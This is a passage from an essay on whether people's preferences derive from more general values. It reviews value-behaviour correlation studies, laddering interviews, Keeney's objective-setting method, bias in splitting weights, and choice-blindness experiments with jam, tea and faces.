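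Homer and Kahle's model fits the claim that preferences for groceries derive from more general ones, but a survey like theirs can't establish the direction of causation. Someone might start shopping at a natural food store because it is near her house, come to like the food, and then begin to see herself as someone who cares about self-fulfilment. To test whether values cause choices, researchers have reminded people of particular values before they make a choice. *Two pre-registered priming studies to unpackage value and behavior correlations* reports two such experiments. Values correlated with choices in both experiments, but the reminders had no strong or consistent effect on values or choices. Because the reminders didn't reliably change people's values, the experiments can't show whether such a change would affect their choices.

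Some values also predict behaviour better than others. Bardi and Schwartz, in *Values and Behavior*, found strong relations for tradition and for stimulation (the desire for novelty and excitement), moderate ones for pleasure and power, and only marginal ones for security, achievement and benevolence. They suggest that social norms may explain the difference. If nearly everyone helps a friend move house because friends expect it, those who care most about others will help hardly more often than anyone else. Benevolence could then still influence those who help willingly, despite the low correlation.

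Lee, Bardi and colleagues, in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, propose that values are more strongly related to behaviour among people who consider them very important. Averages may therefore also understate the relation for these people. Two diners who care little about health may order similar lunches even if one cares slightly more, because neither cares enough to give up a burger. Ajzen and colleagues describe a similar result from a study of students' attitudes to a proposed graduation exam. Among the third of students the exam would affect most, attitudes correlated at 0.82 with a combined measure of what they did to oppose it, compared with 0.53 among the third it would affect least.

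In *How Far Into the Future Can Values Predict Behavior?*, Lake, Sneddon and colleagues followed between 2,333 and 3,135 Australian adults. The values people considered highly important correlated more strongly with their behaviour one and two years later than less important values did. This is difficult to explain if people make up their values each time a researcher asks, but easier if, as Chater thinks, they remember and repeat what they did before, because stable habits would also lead people to describe themselves consistently.

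Researchers can also investigate what people want from an act by finding which values correlate with it. *Applying Personal Values to Unveil Motivations Underlying Behaviors* proposes inferring the motives for a kind of behaviour from the whole pattern of values associated with it, and illustrates this with a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of many studies, on behaviour that helps or harms others. If people who eat lentils tend to value nature more than others do, but value their own safety no more, concern for the environment is a likelier motive than concern for health. A pattern across thousands of people can still mislead about any one of them, since a particular person may eat lentils for her health.

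General values may also carry more weight in decisions about the distant future. Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman proposed that people think about distant events more abstractly and give more weight to their central features. On Monday, a diner might think of Friday's lunch as "eating properly", but on Friday she might think of it as a choice between soup and a burger. If they are right, her answers to questions about her values would predict her plans for lunch better than her actual choice.

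### Asking why until the answers stop

Correlations show at most that a value and a choice go together. Market researchers developed a method for finding the steps between them. In 1982 Jonathan Gutman proposed that shoppers connect a product's features to the consequences of using it, and those consequences to their values, in what he called a means-end chain. In 1988 Thomas Reynolds and Gutman explained how to find these chains with an interview technique called laddering. The interviewer first gets a shopper to name a difference between products that matters to her, for example by asking which of two brands she prefers and why. The interviewer then asks why that difference matters to her, and keeps asking why each answer matters until the shopper has nothing to add.

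One of their examples comes from a study of salty snacks. It starts with a woman's preference for flavoured crisps.

| Step | Her answer | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flavoured crisps | Feature of the product |
| 2 | They have a strong taste | Feature of the product |
| 3 | She eats less | Consequence |
| 4 | She doesn't get fat | Consequence |
| 5 | She has a better figure | Consequence |
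| 6 | Self-esteem | Value |

This research method follows the same pattern as Hume's conversation about exercise, and it can uncover links that an observer would probably miss. Someone who saw her buy strongly flavoured crisps would assume that she liked the flavour. Researchers can also test the beliefs that the ladder identifies. If the ladder is correct, learning that people eat more crisps when the flavour is stronger should make her begin to prefer plain ones.

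But the method almost guarantees a general answer. A person who hears "why is that important to you?" five times will eventually mention happiness, health or self-respect, whether or not she was pursuing any of them in the shop. When a shopper gets stuck, Reynolds and Gutman suggest asking her to imagine being without the product, or asking why other people might feel as she does. These questions help people who are embarrassed to talk about themselves, but they also help people who have no answer to invent one, and the written ladder looks the same in both cases.

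### Means and fundamental objectives

Ralph Keeney, whose additive model with Raiffa turns a person's concerns into a score for each option, used the same question for a different purpose. In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992) he advised people facing a difficult decision to list everything they wanted from it and ask why each item was important. An item is a means objective if it is important because it helps to achieve something else on the list, and a fundamental objective if it is simply one of the things the person cares about in the decision. Keeney also asked people to divide fundamental objectives into parts. For example, a diner might divide health into a sound heart and plenty of energy, whereas eating less salt is a means to health.

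Mixing means with ends leads people to count the same thing twice. Suppose a diner gives health a weight of 3 and taste a weight of 4. The soup is healthier and the burger tastier, so the burger wins by 4 to 3. If she adds "low in salt" with a weight of 2, the soup wins by 5 to 4. But if she cares about salt only for the sake of her health, the extra 2 points are for something she has already counted.

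Keeney's fundamental objectives need not be basic preferences, because they are fundamental to a particular decision. The diner can treat health as fundamental when she chooses lunch, even though she wants it only in order to live longer. Keeney's advice is also meant to improve decisions, and it would be just as useful to someone who had never connected lunch with her health until an analyst asked about it.

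### What people leave out

Keeney's method requires people to be able to list what they want. In "Generating Objectives" (2008), Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Keeney tested whether they can. In one study, students listed everything that mattered to them in choosing an internship. They then read a longer list of possible objectives and marked those relevant to them. Across all three studies, participants left out nearly half of the objectives they later marked. A student who marked fourteen objectives had typically listed only seven or eight. Participants considered the missing objectives almost as important as the ones they had listed. The researchers found the same pattern among people making a real decision at a technology firm.

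If people can't list half of what matters to them in choosing a job, their explanations of why they chose a lunch are likely to be incomplete too. Defenders of the derivation view can say that people had the missing objectives all along, just as a word one can't recall is still in memory. But reading the longer list might have created some of these concerns. A student who had never thought about the quality of an employer's training might agree that it was important once she read the phrase. Researchers could test this by asking students to choose between internships before showing them the list. If those who later marked training had already tended to choose internships that offered it, the concern probably existed before they read the word.

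In further experiments, published in 2010, Bond, Carlson and Keeney tried to help people think of more objectives. Showing them a few examples did little. People thought of more when the researchers gave them categories to fill in, or told them that they had missed important objectives and asked them to try again. The additional objectives were about as good as the original ones. This favours the idea that people forget some of their concerns, because a category name or a request to try again doesn't supply the objective. It also means that when a person runs out of answers depends partly on how hard someone presses her, which is a problem for laddering.

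### Dividing health into parts

People also have to say how much each objective matters. In 1988 Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt found that people gave a concern more total weight when it was split into several detailed items than when it appeared as a single item. Dividing health into a sound heart, a healthy weight and plenty of energy adds nothing to what health includes, so a person with settled weights should give the three parts the same total weight as she gave health.

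One explanation is that people spread weight too evenly over whatever items they see. Suppose a diner's real weights, out of 100 points, are 35 for health, 45 for taste and 20 for price, but she states weights halfway between these and an equal split among the items she sees.

| Concern | Real weight | Stated weight, three items | Stated weight, health divided into three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 35 | 34 | 47.5 |
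| Taste | 45 | 39 | 32.5 |
| Price | 20 | 27 | 20 |

If the soup is healthier, the burger is tastier and they cost the same, an analyst who uses health, taste and cost as the three items will conclude that the person choosing prefers the burger. If the analyst splits health into three items, he or she will instead conclude that the person prefers the soup.

In this example she has real weights and reports them badly. But the experiment's results would fit equally well if she had no settled weights until someone asked, in which case neither column is more accurate. If Fischhoff is right that people may work out most of their values from a few basic ones, she could have three lasting concerns and still have to make up the weights when asked.

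Dividing health into parts may remind people of benefits they had forgotten, much as a category name does. If so, the extra weight is a correction, and the most accurate weights should come from dividing every concern in equal detail. But nobody knows what equal detail would be. Taste could have three parts (saltiness, texture and warmth) or ten, and a person's stated weights may depend on how many the analyst lists.

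### Defending a jam one didn't choose

The experiments on objectives and weights concern what people say before or apart from a choice, while Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and colleagues studied what people say immediately afterwards. In "Magic at the Marketplace" (2010), they set up a stall in a supermarket and asked 180 shoppers to taste two jams or smell two teas and choose the one they preferred. They then asked each shopper to try the chosen one again and explain the choice. Each jar had two compartments and a lid at both ends, so the experimenters could turn it over unnoticed and give some shoppers the jam or tea they had rejected.

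Shoppers noticed only about a third of these switches. Even with flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half. Shoppers who missed a switch explained why they preferred something they had just turned down. Some may have felt something was wrong and been too polite to mention it, though the researchers counted a switch as noticed if the shopper voiced suspicions afterwards.

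A shopper who fails to notice the switch may have had little preference between the jams, though this is less plausible for cinnamon and grapefruit than for more similar pairs. She may also have had a good reason for her original choice, such as a liking for cinnamon, and failed to recognise the taste of what she chose. The experiment shows that people can sincerely give an explanation that cannot be their reason for choosing, since it describes a jam they rejected. It doesn't show that they choose for no reason.

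In a 2005 experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to explain why they had chosen a photograph of a face, after switching some of the photographs for ones they had not chosen. People's explanations for the switched faces were as detailed, emotional and confident as their explanations for faces they had chosen. Researchers therefore can't rely on these qualities to identify false explanations and discard them. Similarly, a diner's fluent account of why she ordered the soup is weak evidence that the account is accurate.

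Explanations can also affect later choices. In another experiment with faces, published in 2014, people who had accepted a switched photograph became more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again. They appear to have learnt what they liked from what they believed they had chosen, as Chater's theory of precedents predicts. This effect would also help people acquire tastes. Someone who eats soup because the canteen has run out of burgers, and later remembers choosing it, may come to prefer soup.

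### Desires that people can't report

Defenders of the derivation view can reply to all these results by citing Pettit and Smith, who argued that a desire can guide a choice without appearing in a person's deliberation. Such a desire need not appear in her explanation of the choice either. For example, a student can choose an internship partly for its training without listing training as an objective.

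Research on attitudes gives this reply some support. Ajzen and colleagues describe Russell Fazio's theory that strong attitudes come to mind automatically and affect how a person sees a situation, even if she lacks the time or interest to think. Someone with a strong dislike of greasy food would notice the fat on the burger first, without having to consider whether she dislikes grease. Fazio measures the strength of an attitude by how quickly people answer questions about it, and attitudes that come to mind quickly generally predict behaviour better.

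Attitudes also predict behavior better when they come from direct experience. In a 1977 experiment, Dennis Regan and Fazio let some people work on five kinds of puzzle and showed others solved examples. They asked everyone how interesting the puzzles were, then watched which ones they attempted in a fifteen-minute free period. Reported interest correlated with two measures of what people did at 0.51 and 0.54 among those who had worked on the puzzles, and at 0.22 and 0.20 among those who had only seen examples. People's reports of what they want are therefore likely to be more reliable for familiar foods than for a dish they have only read about.

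But people can report these attitudes when asked, even if they don't think about them while choosing. We would need other evidence for a desire that no one can report, and measures designed to avoid self-report have a mixed record. From the 1940s psychologists tried disguised questions and physical signs such as sweating palms and widening pupils. Ajzen and colleagues say that the few early studies that compared these methods with direct questions found that direct questions predicted behaviour better. These findings don't rule out desires that people can't report.

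The options-first view is weakened little by people's failure to explain their choices, since it doesn't rely on their explanations. It has more difficulty explaining how people apply a value to a kind of choice they have never faced, because a summary of old choices gives no reason why the new one should fit. Most of the studies of values don't test this, because they ask about familiar behaviour, and a person may have based her answers about her values on that behaviour.

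The best evidence for the no-fixed-base view is that the weight people say they give a concern changes with how many parts it is divided into, and that people explain choices they didn't make. However, the Australian adults' most important values were still associated with their behaviour two years later, which suggests that people don't improvise everything they say about what they want.

Interviews are least useful for testing the view that derived preferences become basic, because people may give their original reason for doing something even if it no longer motivates them. The woman who bought flavoured crisps may have first chosen them to eat less and now simply like the taste, yet still mention her figure when an interviewer asks why she buys them. If she heard that strong flavours make people eat more and kept buying the same crisps, her answer would probably explain how her preference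 began, not what sustains it.
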